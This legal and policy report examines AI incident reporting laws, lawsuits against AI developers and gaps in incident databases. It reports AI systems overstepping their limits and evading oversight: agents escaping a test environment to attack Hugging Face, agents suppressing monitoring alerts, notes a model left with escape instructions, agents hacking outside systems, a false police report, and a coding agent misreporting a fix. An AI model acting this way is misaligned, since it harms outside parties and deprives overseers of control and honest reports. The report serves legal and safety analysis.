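| Moran's bill, H.R. 9477 | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Attempts to evade human control, theft of models, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days, or sooner for urgent risks | The Commerce Department, other agencies and congressional leaders |
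| H.R. 9333 | Anyone who chooses to | Flaws in AI systems | None | Not yet settled |

In Europe, the two duties cover different products. The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance that Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which are defined by their use, while Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance on Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026.

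California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also share a definition of a critical safety incident, which appears in both AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
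- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

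These definitions leave out most of the failures that could injure an ordinary user. The man's case would probably not qualify, because a chatbot that flatters its user has not escaped human control, and the small company behind the chatbot may not have trained a frontier model.

The definitions can also leave out dramatic failures, such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported for the news site Mission Local that about 700 agents took part. A California emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

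The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The episode shows that a company may disclose a serious failure without a legal duty or special protection. But the attack had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet. A failure that only its own staff had seen would better test whether it discloses failures voluntarily.

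Most of these duties also begin only when a company learns of an incident. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin once the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. A developer that investigates less will have less to report, so these duties create the same incentive for ignorance that supporters of constructive notice want to remove.

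New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue under the act itself, but it does not limit their rights under other laws. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues support California's approach but think the state must still ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

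### Confidential reports and other developers

Even a complete report to the government would not put other developers on notice if they could not read it. California and New York both exempt critical incident reports from their public records laws. New Jersey's test and the European defence both depend on whether the information was available, so a court could hardly blame the chatbot company for failing to read a report that the state withheld from the public.

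The exemptions do not necessarily keep a report from someone suing the company that filed it. Neither state's reporting provisions include a bar like Moran's on discovery or use in court, so a plaintiff could request the report and use it to prove the company's actual knowledge. The same report would not be evidence of notice in a case against a different developer.

This creates a serious problem for graded notice. The most detailed technical reports will often come from companies that can examine their own models' logs. If those reports stay confidential, other developers will have notice mainly of news stories and research papers. The rung for official findings may have almost nothing on it, even though government offices hold the information that belongs there.

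Annual summaries will help only a little. California must publish its first after January 1, 2027, and New York a year later, but both states' summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. A competitor who read that three models had deceived their developers would know that deception was worth investigating, but not what had triggered it or how to test for it. Such a summary would provide, at most, one of the lower grades of notice.

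A better approach would be for the agency to publish an alert that describes what the model did and under what conditions, and includes a test other developers could run, without naming the company that reported the failure. Other developers would then have notice of an official finding, while the original report could keep its protection. Aviation's reporting system already does something similar: it removes names from reports and regularly publishes information about hazards.

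A company's identity would be harder to hide in AI than in aviation, because few companies build frontier models and a description of the failure might reveal which one was responsible. Some details could also help attackers. Wei and Heim consider shared information about safety hazards essential for learning but note that publishing security weaknesses carries risks. An alert about a jailbreak might have to leave out the wording that defeated the safeguards, though one about flattery could safely include the test questions.

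Neither bill in Congress combines protection with publication. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor for Moran's bill, which would protect companies' reports but exempt them from public disclosure. The bipartisan H.R. 9333, or *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support voluntary reporting and develop a national database of AI flaws. A flaw would not need to have hurt anyone, so the database could include test results that existing incident databases usually reject.

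The agency would still have to decide when reporters should make flaws public. The proposed replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), contains no immunity, privilege or bar on using reports in court. A company that added a flaw to a public database could put its competitors on notice, but it would also create evidence that it knew about the flaw. Its competitors would receive the warning without the same risk, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to report first.

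## What AI lawsuits have shown about notice so far

Companies have some reason to fear that their own disclosures will be used against them. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general quoted reports that OpenAI had published about its own models. In most of the prominent AI lawsuits, the plaintiffs also argue that a company knew of a danger from its own tests, users or staff. They rarely ask a court to impute to the company knowledge of what outsiders had published.

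Many of these claims are still only allegations. California makes its case "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes its allegations but does not claim first-hand knowledge of them. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to OpenAI's account in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General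 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably and may take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases, but the complaint says it deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI then allegedly ran these models in a flawed test environment without proper oversight, although it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

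Those are allegations of actual knowledge, but another is harder to classify. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If employees saw the signs and did nothing, the company had actual knowledge, but if they missed them, Bonta needs something closer to constructive notice. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

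Even then, the signs concerned OpenAI's own agents. The company would be in much the same position as Kmart, which had not inspected its own aisle, and the court would not have to decide whether OpenAI should have read a paper about somebody else's model. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Because OpenAI had promised to monitor its own models, it could not easily argue that it had no duty to look for these signs.

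OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A long series of earlier escapes would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another, but the total does not show how many happened before July, how serious they were or when anyone at the company noticed them.

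Some of Bonta's other evidence also came too late to have warned OpenAI about the July attack. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This evidence is more relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates.

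Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and the state's nuisance law, which lets officials act against dangers to the public. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. He is also asking the court to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

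Neither ground is an ordinary negligence claim by an injured person. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. A judge could find those promises misleading without deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen, so California could win the case without changing the law on constructive notice much.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major labs had found. In the statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. This was a press statement rather than a legal defence, but it may help people suing other companies, because a large developer would struggle to say it could not have known of a problem that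 every major lab had identified.

The two sides also disagree about access to OpenAI's records. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Public reports become more valuable as evidence if a company can keep its internal records from a plaintiff.

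Investigators can also use public reports to decide which internal records to ask for. In August a group of Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack. They said the attack had followed a series of warning signs and presented their allegations as drawn from public reporting and technical findings, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Their requests in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covered any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, as well as notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. If those records show that staff had raised concerns, the attorneys general will have evidence of actual knowledge and will not need the court to impute knowledge to OpenAI.

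### Warnings from a company's own users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody had intervened. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing on GPT-4o into a week. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

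If no person at OpenAI read the flags, a court would have to decide whether the company had actual knowledge of what its software detected or merely should have known. California's rules on shops impute an employee's knowledge of a hazard to the owner, but software is not an employee. The Raines have a strong argument that OpenAI at least should have known, because it built the system to find this danger.

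Other plaintiffs say that they or other users warned OpenAI more directly. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions and that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Paul Hebert, who says ChatGPT harmed him psychologically, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. British Columbia, which is suing over a mass school shooting, alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

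Such messages could be evidence of notice, like the complaints in Florence Vassallo's implant case. It is much easier to prove that a company received a message than that it should have found a paper.

### Florida's suit

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a complaint against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and that it suppressed internal safety warnings.

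The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, also accuses the defendants of ignoring "external" warnings. That accusation is closer to the question of public reports, but a company can only ignore a warning it has received, so this still sounds like an allegation of actual knowledge.

The most prominent incident in Florida's complaint is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. Court documents revealed more than 270 messages between him and ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Those messages might show what ChatGPT told the shooter, but Florida would need other evidence to prove that OpenAI's staff knew or should have known about them.

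Uthmeier also relies on evidence that ChatGPT flatters its users. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio does not prove flattery, since the correct answer to many users' questions is yes. OpenAI's admission about the GPT-4o update is better evidence for Florida.

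At least eight states were suing OpenAI by November, according to Boone. They accuse it of harming children, deceiving adults and giving dangerous medical advice. If one of those cases reaches trial, the court may examine facts similar to those involving the man who stopped taking his heart medication.

### The public material that plaintiffs cite

Four advocacy groups filed the suit that relies most heavily on public statements. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development of their models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Like Bonta, they are using the Unfair Competition Law.

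The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies "know" they have no reliable way to control their systems. It quotes executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of an AI catastrophe.

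The groups also cite news reports of particular incidents. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. These incidents involve only two of the five defendants, which also include Google, Meta and SpaceX. The groups do not need to argue that Google should have read about the false police report, because they allege that all five companies already know their own systems are unsafe.

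The table shows when the main public material in these suits appeared.

| Public material | Lawsuit | Could it have warned the company in time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, August 2025 | *Raine* | No. Adam Raine had died four months earlier. |
| OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had been too flattering, April 2025 | Florida | Not before the university shooting earlier that month, but it could have warned of later harm. |
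| A study by the BBC, NPR and others of chatbots' answers about the news, October 2025 | Florida | Only of later harm, and only about errors in reporting the news. |
| OpenAI's reports on monitoring, October and November 2026 | California | Not before the July attack. |
| News reports about agents' break-ins and other misconduct, September and October 2026 | Advocacy groups | Only of later incidents. |
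| A Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of highly capable AI, April 2025 | Advocacy groups | Yes, but the passage they cite concerns catastrophe in general, not a specific failure. |

Late evidence can still help show what a better test would have revealed. The Massachusetts court wanted that kind of proof from plaintiffs who blame a manufacturer for not testing. The Raines, for example, cite the system card because OpenAI retested GPT-4o for it. They allege that the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations.

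None of the material in the table comes from an incident database, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Plaintiffs have good reasons to prefer company documents. An internal warning can support punitive damages, which constructive notice rarely can, and it avoids an argument over how much a developer must read. Most defendants are also large companies with their own safety researchers, so they probably have such documents. The scarcity of claims based on outside research therefore doesn't mean that judges have rejected them.

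### Rulings on what a company knew

The first important ruling on notice in a chatbot death came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She sued the company and Google, where the company's founders had worked on chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence and failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and accepted that releasing it could have created a foreseeable risk of harm.

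Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to allege that Google had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She alleged that Google had earlier declined to release the founders' chatbot because of safety concerns, and the judge found her allegations of knowledge sufficient for the claim to continue.

At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. A jury might have found that Google knew much less, or that its worries about one chatbot did not apply to another. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms, so no court will decide those questions in her case.

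A Georgia court went further in *Walters v. OpenAI*, also in May 2025, because it had evidence as well as allegations to consider. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found out that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

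Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could make false statements about people. The court thought accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, because developers would be liable for their models' mistakes however careful they had been. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

The court also considered actual malice, which in defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. It held that OpenAI's knowing ChatGPT could make mistakes did not mean it was aware that this particular statement was probably false. OpenAI's warnings to users showed that it knew about the errors, but they also helped it win. The court saw them as evidence of care and as a reason not to take the output as fact.

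This reasoning does not transfer easily to physical injuries, though developers will want to apply it there. Actual malice concerns the publisher's state of mind about one statement, while negligence usually depends on the type of danger. The man who stopped taking his medication would not have to prove that the chatbot company knew about his conversation.

The negligence part of the Georgia ruling is more relevant to him. If his lawyers showed only that chatbots sometimes give bad advice, a court could answer as the Georgia court did. The papers on flattery are more specific, but his lawyers would still need an expert to explain why a reasonable developer would have tested for flattery. The Georgia decision came from a trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

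*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best example of an outside warning in a case that reached a verdict. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver looked for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla was at fault for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for.

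The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, had raised the same problem with Tesla less than two years before. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the agency recommended that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The plaintiffs used the agency's warnings and earlier Autopilot crashes to argue that Tesla knew about the danger. Earlier crashes must still meet the substantial similarity test, but a letter recommending a specific precaution to the manufacturer is direct evidence of what it was told.

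In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims over Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings go to trial, along with the claim for punitive damages. She held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator and had admitted he was not watching the road.

In August the jurors put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the agency's warnings affected the outcome.

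The agency's recommendations had most of the features that a supporter of graded notice would want in a strong report. They came from an official investigation of a real crash, and they identified a fault and a remedy well before the accident at issue. But they also concerned Tesla's own product, and the agency had sent them to Tesla. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that the company had actual knowledge, without needing the court to decide whether it should have searched for the information.

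### Questions that remain undecided

No court in these cases has held that a developer knew, as a matter of law, what was in a research paper that none of its staff had read. None has decided whether an entry in an incident database can give notice to a company that never received it, or whether one developer's system card puts its competitors on notice. In principle, the expert standard from the asbestos and drug cases could cover all three kinds of document. A judge would first have to decide what an expert in AI development reads, and neither *Garcia* nor *Walters* settled that.

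The cases most likely to produce an answer may also be the most likely to settle, because a large company with damaging internal documents has a reason to avoid trial. If such a case does go to trial, the plaintiffs can rely on those documents instead of public reports. A failure-to-warn claim against a small developer that had done little research of its own would be a clearer test. The plaintiff would need a specific paper that appeared before the injury and examined a method the developer used, and the developer would have to show that it had never seen the paper. The man with the heart medication would have such a case, but none of the lawsuits described here has put those facts before a court.

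## How complete the databases are, and how reporting bias distorts them

If a court decides whether a database entry can give notice, a plaintiff might point to dozens of entries about the same kind of failure, and a developer might answer that it searched the databases and found nothing. Both arguments depend on coverage, the share of real failures that a database records. Nobody knows how large that share is, and it differs greatly from one kind of failure to another.

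### How many incidents the databases contain

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. These totals overlap because both databases draw on much of the same news coverage.

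Allmendinger and colleagues merged these two databases with AIAAIC and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, including any that also appeared in the OECD monitor. The other 6,129, about two-thirds of the total, came from the monitor and had no match in either of the other databases, which human editors maintain.

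The merged total is still approximate. A language model decided which records described the same event, with instructions to keep records separate when in doubt. This can leave duplicates in the total, but it reduces the risk of erasing an incident through a wrong match. The model also removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.

The incidents a developer finds can depend heavily on which database it searches. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so some of the 1,143 may also have been in the other databases. Even so, a maker of AI toys that searched only the AI Incident Database would probably have missed most of the 1,331 incidents.

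### What companies disclose about themselves

The databases rely on journalists partly because companies rarely describe their own failures in public. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tried to add companies' accounts of what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 163 reports that the editors had labelled as responses. Only five were official statements volunteered by the developer or the company using the system. The rest were mostly quotations journalists had obtained, or reactions from victims, schools and lawmakers.

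Securities law separately requires listed American companies to tell investors about risks, including those from AI, that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can also be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used these rules to test whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their systems later caused.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed both before and after the event, they checked whether the filing in force when the incident began mentioned the incident's type of risk, and whether the next filing did.

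| When did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in two-thirds of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and attacks, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

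An incident's absence from a company's filings is weak evidence that the company didn't know about it. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon mentioned no harm from AI in its annual reports before and after the accident, but it almost certainly knew about the accident. It may have considered one accident too small to matter to its investors.

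When a filing does mention a risk, a plaintiff can use the filing as evidence of actual knowledge, though often only of a broad danger. In August 2018 Microsoft told investors that datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". Three months later, a database recorded a study that found Microsoft's face-analysis software assigned more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to white ones. The filing shows that Microsoft knew about bias in general, but it did not mention emotion detection.

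Such general language is common. One of the models classified earlier passages from a sample of 94 incidents where the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It classified 46 passages as specific to the kind of system involved and 43 as general. The other five did not describe the harm.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have followed a general trend more than they learned from their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident involving that company. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the researchers name OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

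### Estimating how often chatbots mishandle talk of suicide

To measure coverage, researchers need an independent estimate of how often a failure happens. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support from them over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

A search of the AI Incident Database returned two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both of the 2024 entries described individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six cases involving individuals, three safety tests and three broader stories, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

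The OECD monitor at first seemed to contain far more cases, with eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the number of conversations in three steps:

1. **Count the users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers took the 18% or so who were in the United States and scaled the number up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
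2. **Estimate how many talk about suicide.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Estimate how often the chatbot responds badly.** From OpenAI's test results, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

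The result is about 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The third step is the weakest. OpenAI's results came from conversations it described as "challenging", and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones. If the true rate in 2024 was 6% instead of 60%, the estimate for that year would fall to 240,000. OpenAI also gave no results for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, but the estimate applies the 60% figure from January onward.

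The second step also has problems, because it applies one company's figure from late 2025 to the whole industry for two years. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. The figure may be very different for chatbots that play characters, because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users. The 0.15% is also a share of people, some of whom may have had several such conversations in a week.

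Mengesha and colleagues suggest that each annual total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would put the total between 1.2 and 4.8 million for 2024 and between 2 and 8 million for 2025. These ranges overlap, so even the increase is uncertain.

The gap between the estimate and the databases is still too large for these errors to explain. Even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations.

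A fair measure of the database's coverage would compare the number of injuries and deaths it records with the number that chatbots contributed to, but nobody has a reliable figure for the latter. Dividing the 12 entries by the 4 million conversations does not measure coverage, because entries and conversations are different units. An entry about one death may cover months of conversations, as one about Adam Raine would, while another may describe a laboratory test or a whole industry. Most of the conversations also probably led to no injury that a journalist could have reported.

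### Six filters between a failure and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The table applies them to the case of the man who stopped taking his heart medication.

| Filter | What has to happen | How his case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm. | His health declines slowly and nobody sees a change. |
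| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure as a cause. | His doctors learn that he stopped his pills, but not that a chatbot agreed with him. |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives. | He deletes the conversation. |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it. | He is embarrassed and tells only his family. |
| Capture | The database picks up the report. | A local newspaper runs the story, but nobody submits it. |
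| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident. | The story does not identify the chatbot, so an editor rejects it. |

Small losses at each filter add up quickly, because the share of failures that reaches the database is the product of all six pass rates. If half of the remaining cases pass each filter, the database records

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6%

of all failures. If 80% pass each filter, it records about 26%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

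One severe filter can exclude as many cases as six moderate ones. If five filters each let through 80% of cases and a sixth lets through only 5%, the database records about 1.6% of cases, the same as if all six let through half. Companies' reluctance to report their own failures could by itself keep most of those failures out of the database, however carefully the editors work.

The same arithmetic produces reporting bias. If two kinds of failure are equally common, but one passes each filter 80% of the time and the other only 50%, the database will contain about 17 entries on the first for every entry on the second. A developer reading it could easily conclude that the second is rare.

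### Which failures reach the databases

A failure is most likely to reach a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and is willing to talk. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company makes a statement. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises people in certain postcodes for years, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

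The people who submit reports add their own biases. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, almost all of them in English. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The researchers thought this might reflect the interests of a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

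The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

The incidents involving children show how databases miss slow, private harms. Jiao and colleagues classified each case by the main harm to the child, and recorded 316 cases of sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates, and 131 of sexual exploitation, but only 79 of addiction or compulsive use. They warn against treating these counts as a ranking of what happens to children most often. A fake image that circulates around a school can lead to a police investigation and news coverage, but a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never do anything a journalist would report.

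Flattery is a similar problem. When a chatbot agrees with its users a little too readily, journalists have nothing to report until a user is badly hurt, and by then the chatbot's part in that user's decision may be hard to see.

News stories also make it difficult to tell whether the model itself was at fault, because a journalist can usually find out that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds, but rarely how the company trained it. Jiao and colleagues attributed only 196 of the 1,331 incidents mainly to the model's behaviour or another technical failure, 779 to how people or organisations had deployed the system, and most of the others to misuse. But they had to choose one main cause for each incident, and the two people classifying the incidents agreed only moderately about causes.

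Technical failures that hurt nobody are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched for them in posts on X, formerly Twitter. The search covered scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developer or user does not want. It also covered related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction, whether or not the system hid it.

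The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. A second model scored the strength of the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least 5. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, a coding agent made up data to support its claim that it had fixed a bug.

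The AI Incident Database contained "only a small fraction" of these incidents. An engineer who reads it to learn how coding agents fail would miss many examples that other engineers had posted publicly.

Most of the posts only just qualified as evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, which allowed for evidence that was incomplete or somewhat doubtful. Screenshots can be faked, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they acknowledge that the line is blurred.

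Collecting incidents from posts on X also introduces bias. People who post about AI there are often programmers or enthusiasts, so coding agents probably appear too often and systems in hospitals and schools too rarely. Combining the posts with the databases would fill some gaps but still not produce a representative sample of AI failures.

### Why the number of reports can rise when the technology improves

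The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

*recorded incidents* = *amount of use* × *failures per use* × *share of failures recorded*

The number of reported incidents can rise because more people use chatbots or because journalists have become more interested in AI, even if each conversation is as safe as before. Readers cannot tell from the total alone whether usage, journalists' interest or safety has changed.

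Incident totals can be misleading, as the self-harm figures show. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025. The estimated number of undesired responses rose by only about two-thirds in that time, while the number of relevant conversations tripled. The estimated share of those conversations with undesired responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. If these estimates are roughly right, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of people they might have harmed grew.

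In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for advanced AI as a whole. They built an index of incidents from database entries, lawsuits and companies' own figures on misuse, and an index of usage from measures such as user numbers and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80%.

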